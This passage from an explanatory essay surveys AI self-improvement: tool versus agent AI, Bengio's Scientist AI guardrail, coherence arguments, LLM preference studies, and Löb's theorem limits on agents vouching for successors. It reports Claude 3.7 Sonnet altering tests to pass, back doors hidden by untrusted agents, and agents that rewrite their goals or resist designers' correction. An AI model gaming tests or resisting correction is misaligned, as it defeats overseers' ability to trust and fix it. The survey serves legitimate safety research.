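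The argument holds only if the list of actions includes changes to the tool and a person follows the plan. One commenter objected that someone who asks for a million paperclips "and stop" shouldn't get a plan for a permanent paperclip-making agent, because such an agent wouldn't stop. The reply was that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does, but not what the plan contains.

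Suppose a programmer asks her coding assistant how it could produce better edits, and it answers that it should run the tests itself instead of waiting for her to paste in the results. The advice is sound and honest, but following it turns the assistant into an agent. She could rule out such suggestions if she accepted the second-best answer. She would still find it hard to recognise a complicated plan that had the same effect indirectly.

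### What the builders did

Karnofsky expected people to resist these pressures and review a tool's suggested improvements. He added in June 2011 that people don't connect software to anything that acts until they are very confident it is safe. Yet his own description of how a greedy owner might approach self-modification was a loop that changes the prediction function, calculates a plan, and repeats until the plan is good enough to display. Nobody in this loop reviews the changes that led to the final plan a person sees.

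He was right that tools would come first. Language models mostly answered questions for several years before developers routinely gave them the means to act. Developers then set out to build agents. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book that warns against building superhuman AI, collects examples from 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected agents to "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to them. In July, two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used the company's latest agent to train a better version of itself. The supplement is not neutral, but these are the companies' own statements.

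Developers also did not wait until they were very confident. According to Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the supplement quotes, the model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers or altering the tests. Anthropic still released it for coding work. By 2026 researchers were running loops such as *Self-Harness*, in which nobody considers each edit individually. Karnofsky's prediction has held up better for building whole models, which Anthropic's systems could not yet do without people in June 2026. Developers seem to have handed over the small steps first while still making the large decisions themselves.

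Tallinn was also closer to right than Karnofsky about competition, since several companies now have similar systems and none has stopped the rest. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that rivalry between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous AI. The record fits this argument but doesn't show how much of the shift towards agents rivalry caused. A company with no competitors might have built agents anyway because its customers wanted them.

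### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the main attempt to build powerful AI that isn't an agent. He and his co-authors divide agency into intelligence, *affordances* (the range of things a system can do) and goal-directedness. They argue that a system needs all three to pose the danger they fear. Their proposed Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, severely limits the affordances and is meant to have no goals.

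It has two components. A *world model* produces theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of an answer $Y$ to a question $X$. It does not pick one favourite theory, but averages over all of them. If $\theta$ is a theory, $\ell(\theta)$ its length in bits and $D$ the data, then in its simplest form

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{\theta} P(Y \mid X, \theta)\,P(\theta \mid D), \qquad P(\theta \mid D) \propto P(D \mid \theta)\,2^{-\ell(\theta)}$$

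Suppose two equally short theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that an action will kill someone and the other predicts that it is harmless. The system should report a probability of about one half that the action will kill someone, where an ordinary model might adopt the harmless theory and express high confidence in it. The factor $2^{-\ell(\theta)}$ favours short theories, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable before the system sees any evidence. The designers hope that this will also penalise theories with a hidden agenda, because describing an agenda takes extra bits.

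Several other features are meant to keep the system from developing goals. It treats "someone wrote that X" and "X is true" as different statements, so that it can learn from human writing by explaining it instead of imitating it. It carries no memory from one question to the next. Most importantly, training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this consequence-invariance in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). This directly responds to Yudkowsky's worry that an explanation is an action chosen for its effect on the reader. The system may predict how its answer will affect the reader, but its training does not favour one effect over another.

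The 2025 proposal also has a reply to Gwern's argument about learning. The system can work out which experiments would best separate the remaining theories, and people carry them out. An experiment is useful only if the theories predict different results, and especially useful if it splits them evenly. A second network, trained on simulated results, would suggest more informative experiments more often. This preserves most of the benefit of choosing one's data without an agent, but it doesn't shorten the wait for people to run the experiments.

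Bengio and his co-authors also want to use Scientist AI for AI research, including research on whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They point out that an untrusted agent might answer with code containing a back door that people might not find. Their proposal looks safest when the research concerns another system. One of their safeguards is to ask questions that don't mention the AI itself, or to ask about an imaginary world in which it has no influence. Users can't easily do either when they ask how to improve Scientist AI, and Byrnes's self-unaware oracle had the same problem.

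Developers normally accept a new version of a system because it works better in use. Under consequence-invariance, they can't choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after deployment, and must use a fixed set of data instead. They may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence. A developer under pressure to improve the system quickly would be tempted to drop this rule, and might break it without noticing.

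Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the design also doesn't prevent anyone from turning the predictor into an agent with a loop like Tallinn's. They propose using a second copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers, but say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. They hope that treaties will be easier to reach if countries can have most of the benefits of AI without agents.

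In the meantime, the project aims to make agents safer. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates the likely consequences, and the surrounding system can use the estimate to decide whether to allow the installation. Replacing the human reviewer with a machine in this way could remove much of the delay that makes people want to drop review altogether.

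So far Scientist AI is mostly a design. In 2025 its authors acknowledged that researchers had tried the necessary methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than the leading models. The 2026 paper supplies a mathematical safety argument. Its main result is that

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \le C \cdot R$$

Here $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well on the training objective, before training has favoured any of them, and $C$ is the most that training could multiply this share by. If one in a billion were dangerous and training could raise that at most a thousandfold, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release from the non-profit that Bengio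 founded to build the system, describes the chance as extremely small under clearly stated conditions. The paper gives arguments rather than evidence that $R$ and $C$ should both be small. It also gives requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but no finished algorithm. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents built on top of the predictor.

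Money is now less of an obstacle for LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reported in September 2026 that the C$300 million would pay for more researchers and for computing power in Canada. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the guardrail as under construction. Bengio told the Guardian when he launched LawZero in 2025 that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. If agents come to improve themselves quickly, the guardrail will have to improve as quickly, and its developers will then face the same pressure to stop checking each new version.

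## Does self-improvement make an agent's preferences consistent?

An agent that installs its own changes might keep inconsistent preferences, with each change undoing the last. Or it might pursue one aim more and more efficiently, which would be dangerous if the aim were wrong. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improvement turns inconsistent agents into efficient ones. He claimed that self-improving systems converge on a single design, an agent that maximises expected utility. The design comes from John von Neumann's work on the economics of choice.

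### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro developed the claim a year later in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). The argument has roughly four steps:

1. The system has goals and acts to achieve them.
2. A better program would achieve almost any goal more easily, so the system has a reason to study its own workings and improve them.
3. If its preferences conflict, it will sometimes spend time, energy or money on changes that cancel out. It could have used those resources for its goals.
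4. A system that studies itself will notice the waste, and if it can edit itself it will remove the cause. It will continue until its choices fit a single utility function, which it will then write down and maximise.

Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *AI prediction case study 5* separates a weak version of his thesis from a strong one. It finds strong support for the weak version, that an AI built only to achieve some goal *could* turn itself into a utility maximiser, since each step towards becoming one would help it achieve the goal. The strong version, that such an AI very probably *would* do so, requires further assumptions.

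Karnofsky complained that Omohundro assumes an agent from the start. Omohundro's definition supports the complaint, because it describes an artificial intelligence as something that "has goals which it tries to accomplish by acting in the world". The argument therefore can't explain why a system would come to have goals. At most, it explains what happens to existing goals that are inconsistent.

### What consistent preferences require

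Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly when someone's choices fit a utility function. Their theorem concerns *lotteries*, meaning sets of outcomes with a probability for each. Write $X \succeq Y$ for "X is at least as good as Y", and $X \succ Y$ for "X is better". The preferences must meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $X \succeq Y$ or $Y \succeq X$ (or both, if the agent is indifferent).
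- *Transitivity*: if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq Z$, then $X \succeq Z$.
- *Independence*: if $X \succeq Y$, then mixing the same chance of some third lottery $Z$ into both doesn't change the order.
- *Continuity*: if $X \succ Y \succ Z$, then some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ is exactly as good as $Y$.

All four hold if and only if there is a function $U$ such that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected $U$.

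People often break the independence condition. Many prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million dollars removed from both options, so no utility function fits both answers. This is the Allais paradox, and many people stick to their answers even after someone explains it to them.

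### The money pump

The usual argument for transitive preferences is that someone could exploit an agent that lacks them. Suppose the coding assistant with circular preferences (fast over short, short over readable, readable over fast) is running the fast version and will pay a dollar's worth of computing time for each swap to a version it likes better. It pays a dollar to replace the fast version with the readable one, another to replace that with the short one, and a third to get the fast one back. It has then spent three dollars and has the same code it started with.

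In the textbook example, a cunning trader offers the swaps. A self-modifying agent can propose the swaps to itself, and nothing stops it from repeating them. This makes Omohundro's third step quite convincing for circular preferences.

The fourth step is weaker. Reversing any one of the three preferences breaks the circle, but each reversal produces a different agent:

| Preference the assistant reverses | Resulting order, best first | What it pays for the same three offers | Version it keeps |
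|---|---|---|---|
| Now prefers short to fast | Short, readable, fast | $2 | Short |
| Now prefers readable to short | Readable, fast, short | $1 | Readable |
| Now prefers fast to readable | Fast, short, readable | Nothing | Fast |

All three agents are consistent, and nobody can pump money out of them. The last repair has the advantage of costing nothing, but only because the assistant happened to start with the fast version. If it had started with the short version, the free repair would have been to rank that one first. An agent that always chose the cheapest repair would end up preferring whatever it already had. The assistant could also become indifferent between all three versions and stop paying for swaps. The argument therefore gives the agent a reason to change its preferences but doesn't determine what it will want afterwards, which is what matters most to anyone worried about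 its goals.

The assistant could also stop wasting money without fixing its preferences. It can't edit them, because they are somewhere in its base model's weights, but it can read a log of its own changes, see that it keeps returning to earlier versions, and add a rule to its harness against reinstalling them. It would then pay 2 dollars and stop at the short version. This limits the loss, but the assistant has still paid to end up with a version it likes less than the one it started with.

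### Can any behaviour be called consistent?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the theorem rules out much less than people suppose. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), he showed how to find a utility function for any behaviour whatever. Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the system would in fact do } a \text{ after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

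The system always scores 1, and anything that behaved differently would sometimes score 0, so the system maximises $U$. The same construction works for a robot that only twitches, or an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter A, though neither is pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. Shah concluded that maximising some utility function isn't enough to show that a system has goals, and neither is intelligence.

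The construction works because $U$ scores whole histories. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where she began with less money, but no one has exploited her, because she wanted the trip. Likewise, an assistant that cycles through three versions and returns to the first might want that sequence. The money pump shows a loss only if the agent cares about which version it ends up with and not about how it got there.

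Shah agreed that nobody would build an intelligent machine that only twitched, but he pointed out that this is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from the mathematics. The fact matters because developers train agents largely on whether they finish tasks, which penalises going round in circles. A good argument that future AI will have goals can start from how developers train it. Shah objects to the view that the theorem makes that argument unnecessary.

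Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepted that any behaviour could be consistent but thought the relevant question was which behaviour is likely. An outsider who can invent a utility function for a system hasn't shown that the system has that function. She compared two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to sit there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

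Her more realistic example is a software assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes she can't attend. An assistant could want exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants the user to have a good membership and to keep her money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two.

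Grace described three ways an agent could be pushed toward consistent preferences. The agent may correct itself, its makers may correct it or select more consistent versions, and consistent agents may outcompete the rest. She expected a corrected agent to want roughly what it wanted before, with less conflict. An agent that sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen would probably settle on about twelve, and would be very unlikely to develop an unrelated desire, such as a desire to twitch. It would also pursue its aims more forcefully, since it would no longer work against itself.

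This seems a better argument than Omohundro's, partly because Grace claimed less. She said that the right way to correct inconsistent preferences is "not obviously well defined", and she wasn't sure that an inconsistent creature should want to correct itself, judged by its own preferences. The coding assistant, for example, thought each of its three swaps was worth a dollar. She also didn't know how strong the pressure to become consistent is. Hundreds of thousands of years of evolution have not made people consistent, although she noted that engineers sometimes achieve quickly what evolution did slowly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that consistency doesn't logically require goals, but that a system that already has some goals is under some pressure to become more consistent.

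### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument at a different point. He pointed out that people often cite von Neumann and Morgenstern as if they had proved that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a *dominated* strategy, one that some other available strategy certainly beats. They proved only that an agent that meets the four conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. Thornley argued that an agent can violate one of these conditions, completeness, without pursuing a dominated strategy.

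An agent with incomplete preferences has some pairs of options that it neither ranks nor considers equally good. If the coding assistant were indifferent between a fast version and a readable one, making the fast one slightly faster would lead the assistant to prefer it, but if its preferences are incomplete here, it would still have no preference after the slight improvement. One can picture such an agent as having several utility functions, say one for speed and one for readability, and preferring one version to another only when it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

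This case also allows a money pump. Suppose the assistant has the improved fast version, $F^+$. It has no preference between $F^+$ and the readable version $R$, so it may swap $F^+$ for $R$. It also has no preference between $R$ and the ordinary fast version $F$, so it may then swap $R$ for $F$, which is certainly worse than the $F^+$ it started with.

In response, Thornley proposes that an agent should never settle for an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the assistant trades $F^+$ for $R$, it turns down $F^+$, so it must refuse $F$ afterwards. It loses nothing, and it still has no preference between $F$ and $R$. The agent needs some memory to follow this rule, which a harness can easily provide. An agent that follows the rule has no waste to notice, so Omohundro's argument gives it no reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

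The rule doesn't help an agent with circular preferences. If each of three options is worse than another of the three, an agent that has turned them all down can't choose any of them without breaking the rule. So Thornley's objection leaves the case for transitivity mostly intact but removes most of the case for completeness. Since a utility function requires both, it doesn't follow that a self-improving agent must end up with one.

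A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence. The commenter also found completeness a reasonable requirement. Completeness is convenient, but people manage without it all the time. For example, someone may be unable to rank two careers, even after a small pay rise in one of them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, argued for changing standard theory, which counts such people as irrational, so that it can guide their choices. It is harder to say whether a powerful AI with gaps in its preferences would be as useful as one without them. If it were less useful, its makers might remove the gaps even though the agent had no reason to remove them itself.

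### A tool with nothing to repair

Karnofsky's tool takes its scoring function $U$ from each request. If a programmer asks for faster code on Monday, shorter code on Tuesday and more readable code on Wednesday, the tool maximises a different $U$ each day and may recommend edits that undo one another. This is no loss to the tool, because it has no goal of preserving earlier results. Grace thought coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

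The programmer does lose something by paying for edits that cancel out. Grace expected mismatches between a system and its owner to produce a similar pressure. In her example, a person refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the person's AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Between them they could have done better, so the person has a reason to change the AI. With a tool, then, the person, not the tool, notices the waste and decides what to do about it. The person might well make their own requests more consistent and leave the tool alone.

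In an automatic loop, most of the consistency comes from the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator gives each version $v$ a fixed score $s(v)$, and the loop installs a successor only if

$$s(v_{k+1}) > s(v_k)$$

Because each new version must score higher than the last, the loop can never return to an earlier version, even if the model proposing the edits has no consistent preferences. This guarantee disappears if the evaluator is another model that only compares versions in pairs, since it may rank B above A, C above B, and A above C. Noisy scores also weaken the guarantee, because a worse version can win by luck. A programmer can therefore build a self-improving system that behaves consistently even if the system never repairs its own preferences, but the programmer chooses what counts as better and may choose badly.

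### Do language models have consistent preferences?

Researchers can now test some of this on language models, which nobody designed to have a utility function. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options in the opposite order, then gave each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ to fit the answers:

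$$\Pr(\text{the model picks } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

Here $d$ is the gap in average utility, $s$ combines the two spreads, and $\Phi$, the bell curve's cumulative distribution, converts $d/s$ into a probability. With a gap of 1 and a spread of 0.5 for each outcome, the model should choose $x$ about 92% of the time.

More capable models fitted this description better. Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for circles like the one in the money pump. Random answers would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average of its outcomes, as expected utility requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named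 the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

This is good evidence that large models rank outcomes in a fairly orderly way when asked, but weaker evidence that the ranking controls what they do. Nearly all the answers were stated preferences about imaginary events, and even the open questions only asked the models what they would do. The format also left little room for the kind of gaps Thornley described, because a model had to choose one of two letters. Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but acknowledged that decisiveness alone doesn't show whether the preferences are coherent.

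One finding by Mazeika and colleagues counts against consistency. They offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after 1 to 60 months, and found that larger models discounted the future *hyperbolically*, as people do. They left out of this analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve. They stressed that hyperbolic discounting gives considerable weight to the distant future, but it is also a standard cause of changing one's mind. Suppose an agent divides the value of money $n$ months away by $1+n$. It prefers $100 now to $150 in a month, which is worth only $75 to it. Asked about $100 in 12 months or $150 in 13, it values them at about $7.70 and $10.70 and chooses to wait. A year later it will want to reverse that choice, and it might pay to do so. These models may therefore have preferences that are orderly at any one moment but conflict over time.

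Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail do so in the same way each time. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided the error into *bias*, the part that recurs, and *variance*, the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Their measure is

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

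A score of 0 means the model always goes wrong in the same way, and a score of 1 means its errors follow no pattern. The tests included multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3.

In all of these tests, errors were more erratic where models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, and those longer than the median were more erratic, although about equally accurate. Length may not be the cause, since erratic reasoning may itself make an attempt longer. When the researchers told models to reason for longer, error-incoherence fell slightly in all but Sonnet 4, which suggests that length alone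 does little to make errors more erratic.

The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions and tended to be more erratic on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is also a ratio, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where larger models reduced bias faster than variance. It happened again when the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The larger of these models learned to aim for that point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

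Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they noted that their tasks had known right answers, and they believed that developers had trained the models towards roughly the right objective. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may pursue it very consistently, and bias would then dominate its errors.

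They also found that averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to the number of answers but doesn't change bias. They thought this impractical for actions in the world, which an agent usually can't undo. Edits to code are an exception, since a loop can try many of them on copies and discard the failures. Self-improvement may therefore suffer less from erratic models than other long tasks do, if the evaluator is reliable.

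The two papers' results are compatible because the papers measure different things. A model could rank outcomes consistently and still fail in a different way each time it tried to reach the best one, just as a chess beginner always wants to win but loses in different ways. A direct test of Omohundro's argument would measure an agent's preferences before and after it edited itself for several rounds. Both papers instead compared models that developers had trained. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found therefore fits Grace's suggestion that the pressure toward consistency can come from an agent's makers. It doesn't show whether an agent would fix inconsistencies in its own preferences.

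## Can an agent that rewrites itself keep its goals?

An agent with perfectly consistent preferences could still lose them by installing a successor with different ones. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to guard against this, because a successor with another goal would probably not achieve the current one. To keep its goal, the agent needs both a reason to keep it and knowledge of what a change to its code will do, and the strictest way to know is by proof.

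### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. It starts with an ordinary program for its task, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher has axioms that describe the hardware, the environment as far as anyone knows it, the utility function and the machine's own initial code. It tries out pairs, each consisting of a possible rewrite and a possible proof, until it proves a *target theorem* of the form

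$$E[U \mid \text{rewrite now}] > E[U \mid \text{leave the program as it is}]$$

It then carries out the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side, the value of leaving the program as it is, takes into account that the program would keep searching and might find a better rewrite later. By proving the theorem, the machine therefore also proves that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, given the axioms and the available computing power.

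The design also protects the machine's goal, because the machine evaluates every rewrite by its current utility function. It would adopt a different function only if it could prove that doing so served the current one.

The proofs are hard to find. Before installing its new search function, the coding assistant would have to prove that the change raises the expected value of all its future work. That would take axioms about how a language model responds to shorter excerpts, which nobody has. Schmidhuber acknowledged a more basic limit. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic can't prove some true statements, so the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. A real machine would also miss those whose proofs are too long to find. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry anyone, since people can't do much without a proof either. That seems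 wrong for software, since programmers constantly adopt changes because they passed some tests.

### Löb's theorem

A different problem arises when the change produces a successor that will itself rely on proofs. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a formal theory that includes arithmetic, write $T \vdash P$ for "$T$ proves $P$", and let $\Box P$ be the statement, inside the theory, that $T$ proves $P$. Then

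$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } T \vdash P$$

In words, if a theory proves the statement "if this theory proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then it already proves $P$. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as a limit on trust, since a proof system can't show that its own proof of a statement would be trustworthy unless it can already prove the statement. This is surprising because anyone who believes that arithmetic proves only truths accepts $\Box P \to P$ for every $P$.

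The proof uses a sentence $L$ that refers to itself and means "if $T$ proves $L$, then $P$".

1. Suppose $T$ proves $L$. Then $T$ also proves that it proves $L$. Combining the two, $T$ proves $P$.
2. $T$ can follow this argument itself, so it proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
3. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box P \to P$. It therefore proves $\Box L \to P$.
4. But $\Box L \to P$ is just what $L$ says, so $T$ proves $L$.
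5. By the first step, $T$ proves $P$.

If $P$ is a falsehood such as $0 = 1$, then $\Box P \to P$ means that $T$ is consistent. So if $T$ proves its own consistency, it also proves that $0 = 1$, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why an agent can't vouch for its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve building very similar agents with similar goals, generation after generation, like tiles repeating across a floor.

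Suppose that an agent $A_1$ takes an action only if it can prove in $T$ that the action is safe. It considers building $A_2$, a faster program that follows the same rule and reasons in the same theory. This ought to be the easiest successor to approve, but $A_1$ gets stuck:

1. By reading $A_2$'s code, $A_1$ proves that $A_2$ will take an action $b$ only if $T$ proves that $b$ is safe.
2. To approve $A_2$, it needs to conclude that any action $A_2$ takes *is* safe.
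3. The missing link is $\Box\,\text{safe}(b) \to \text{safe}(b)$, for every $b$ that $A_2$ might consider.
4. By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this link only for actions that it already proves safe.
5. So if $A_1$ could prove the link for every action, $T$ would prove every action safe, including deleting all the user's files.

If $A_1$ instead examined each of $A_2$'s actions beforehand, $A_2$ could never do anything that $A_1$ hadn't already worked out, and there would be little point in building it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute) calls the underlying idea the Vingean principle. MIRI explains in *New report* (2015) that an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent building a smarter successor therefore has to reason about it in general terms, and Löb's theorem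 obstructs this kind of reasoning.

If everything that $T$ proves is true, $A_2$ will take only safe actions, even though $A_1$ can't prove it. An agent that insists on proof would then reject a good successor. The greater risk is that its designers would relax the standard of proof so that it could accept one, without knowing which weaker standard is good enough.

### Ways around the obstacle

The designers could give each successor a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each $T_{n+1}$ add to $T_n$ the assumption that everything $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that reasons in $T_{10}$ can then approve a successor that reasons in $T_9$. But each generation can prove less than its parent, and after ten generations the agent can no longer approve a successor.

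*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. In the simplest version, the successor gives the first agent a proof that an action is safe, and the first agent checks it before acting. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the first agent checks the proof itself and doesn't have to infer that the action is safe from the fact that a proof exists. The successor is then a tool in Karnofsky's sense. For a program that rewrites itself, the equivalent is a limit on which parts of its code it may change. But if the program can't change the checker, the checker never improves, and the rest of the system has to wait for it.

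A third approach changes the logic. Löb's theorem follows from self-reference and three assumptions about a reasoner: it accepts the consequences of what it believes, believes that it believes what it believes, and believes whatever its own logic proves. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are built on logics that become inconsistent once they allow self-reference. The paper offers two logics that avoid this problem. But any logic that allows self-reference must weaken at least one of the three assumptions to escape the theorem, and all three sound desirable in a careful reasoner.

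Using probability instead of proof looks more promising. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and sketches some first results for agents that maximise expected utility. The paper also has to deal with another reason an agent might rewrite itself: it expects to make decisions that it would now regret. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses it $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. Given the chance before the toss, that agent would rewrite itself into one that pays, while keeping the same goal of getting more money.

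Demski and colleagues therefore use *updateless* agents, which choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. If rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks, an updateless agent that fixes its whole plan at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. This result is rather empty, because an agent with a complete plan has no later decisions to trust. An agent that decides one step at a time can get stuck. Suppose it can earn $10 by pressing a green button twice or $5 by pressing a red one twice. It may press red because it expects to press red the other time. Demski and colleagues first rule out such cases with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable", then try narrower assumptions. They describe these results as mathematical sketches that are still far from offering much practical advice.

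### Three ways to value the future

Suppose that an agent can foresee exactly what a change to its code would do. Whether it keeps its goal then depends on how it values the future. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, considered agents that maximise

$$E\left[\sum_{k} \gamma^{k}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $u$ scores it between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later scores count for less. If the agent can replace $u$, the formula becomes ambiguous in two ways. It could use the present $u$ or the future one. And the agent could predict its later actions from its present program or from the program it is about to install.

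In Everitt and colleagues' example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and scores a point for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives full marks to everything. Suppose it has ten games left and expects to win six of them. If it makes the change, it will have no reason to play well and will win only one. Ignoring the discount, the two options look like this to three kinds of agent:

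| Agent | Goal used to score the games | Play it expects after the change | Value of keeping its goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Doesn't matter | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As good as now | 6 | 6 | Could do either |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Careless | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent gets ten points no matter how badly it plays. It may then care only about surviving to keep collecting them, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent has the right goal but assumes its actions can't affect its own workings, so it might change its goal by accident, much as a Mars rover might drive into a rock and damage its computer.

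Everitt and colleagues proved that if the first version of a realistic agent chooses optimally, every later version it turns itself into will also choose optimally by the original goal. Designers therefore don't have to punish self-modification. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, and will avoid harmful ones. The result holds for all of the agent's best plans, whereas an earlier theorem by Bill Hibbard showed only that at least one of them leaves the agent unmodified.

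So Omohundro's claim about goals is right for one kind of agent and wrong for the other two. Even where it is right, the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, not changes to what the function measures, so the chess agent might still tamper with the chess program until it reported a win. The agent also protects whatever goal it starts with, so it will resist designers who discover that they specified the goal wrongly. If they intended it to learn its goal gradually, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also give up exploration, because trying unfamiliar moves usually loses points. An agent that keeps its goals is therefore safe only if its first goal was right and nobody needs to change it.

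### Small errors that grow

The theorem also assumes that the agent always picks the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it sometimes picks an action that is worse than the best by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps, the agent may have lost as much as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

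of the value it could still obtain. The second term is everything there is to lose. The first grows exponentially.

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent can score at most 10 points. Suppose it tolerates errors of 0.01 and can install a successor that will behave well for 66 steps and then lose all 10 points. Discounted to the present, that loss is less than 0.01, so the agent may install the successor. An agent that couldn't rewrite itself would reach the same step with its original program and choose again, about as well as before. More patient agents deteriorate more slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, total loss takes more than 900 steps.

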